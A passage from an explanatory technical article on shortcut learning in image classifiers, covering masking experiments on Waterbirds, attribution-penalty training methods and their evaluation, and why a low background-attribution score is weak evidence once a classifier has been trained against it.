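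Achara and colleagues tested those locations by masking an eighth of each image. On Waterbirds, using masks from the shortcut groups to hide the regions that contributed most to task alignment lowered accuracy by 26.5 points for a ResNet-50 and 18.5 for a vision transformer. Random masks lowered it by 8.7 and 2.6 points, respectively. Masking the regions that contributed most to shortcut alignment raised accuracy by about one point but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and scene. The masks may have covered too little of the land or water, since most of the scene remained visible.

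Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the networks worked better, narrowing the gap on Waterbirds by 5.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 9.7 for the transformer. The method needs the same extra networks and attribute labels as OSCAR, plus correct labels for the images used to estimate each group's error rate. The selected images also depend on the training run. Only 26% to 53% of the riskiest images were the same between separately trained sets of networks.

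### Training a classifier to lower its background score

If an audit finds too much attribution in the background, the developers may train the classifier to reduce it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on gradients in parts of the input that people had marked as irrelevant. The training procedure then minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_class + λ × L_map

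L_class measures classification errors, L_map measures attribution in the wrong places, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, describe a general version of the 2017 penalty that works with other attribution methods:

L_map = Σ_B Â_p²

Here Â_p is the attribution of pixel p divided by the largest absolute attribution in the image. In the earlier ten-pixel example, the largest absolute attribution is 3 and seven background pixels have attributions of 1 or −1, so the penalty is 7/9.

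Rao and colleagues propose another penalty, the energy loss:

L_map = −Σ_T max(A_p, 0) / Σ max(A_p, 0)

The energy loss equals the positive-only background share minus one. In the ten-pixel example, the share is 50%, so the loss is −0.5. Training with this loss therefore directly lowers the score that an auditor might later use. The loss does not require attribution to be spread evenly over the target region, which is useful when the mask is a box that also contains some background.

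Several studies report better performance on changed images. Ross and colleagues found that their models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training. Rao and colleagues needed only a small number of boxes to improve accuracy on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears in its usual scene but half of the test birds do not. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that ordinary attribution maps are too unreliable to train on, and add an objective that makes them more robust. They report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 8%.

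*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes ISNet, a method that penalises background relevance in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper argues that these maps track how each unit influences the next layer, so reducing background relevance limits the background's influence on the output. It concludes that the network learns to ignore the background. The maps can't guarantee this, since two networks with identical outputs can have different relevance maps. Accuracy on images with changed backgrounds is better evidence for the claim.

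The results of Dembinsky and colleagues are less encouraging. The penalties they tested on pictures of clothing changed the attribution maps much more than the accuracy. Even the small gain in accuracy is probably overstated, because they chose each penalty's weight by its accuracy on the same kind of test, where the shortcuts no longer matched the label.

The type of shortcut also mattered in their experiments, which compared a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the label, and a colour cast over the whole picture. Training on pictures of the garment alone worked best against the square and against backgrounds strongly linked to the label, because those pictures contain neither. It helped less against the colour cast, which also tints the garment. Attribution penalties were more competitive there, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. Several methods also lowered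 accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, as expected if the network had stopped using it.

If a classifier has been trained to lower its background score, a low score is weak evidence that it ignores the background, because this training can make attribution maps look clean without changing the classifier's behaviour. Suppose that, after ordinary training, 80% of classifiers that ignore the background get a low score, compared with 20% of those that use it. A low score is then four times as likely for a classifier that ignores the background. If training against the score raises these figures to 95% and 85%, a low score is only about 1.1 times as likely, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

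*Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises evidence outside the marked object. Its maps concentrate more on the objects, but it acknowledges that this alone does not demonstrate less reliance on the background. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developers trained against attribution maps, and should use an intervention test if they did.

Dembinsky and colleagues provide one such test. They show the classifier pictures with only the garment and pictures with only the shortcut, then subtract the accuracies:

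foreground preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

A classifier that is 80% accurate on pictures of the garment alone and 30% accurate on pictures of the background alone has a foreground preference of 50 points. But if the classifier was trained on pictures of the garment alone, half of this test uses the same kind of picture as its training. Accuracy on complete pictures with mismatched shortcuts is then a more independent check.
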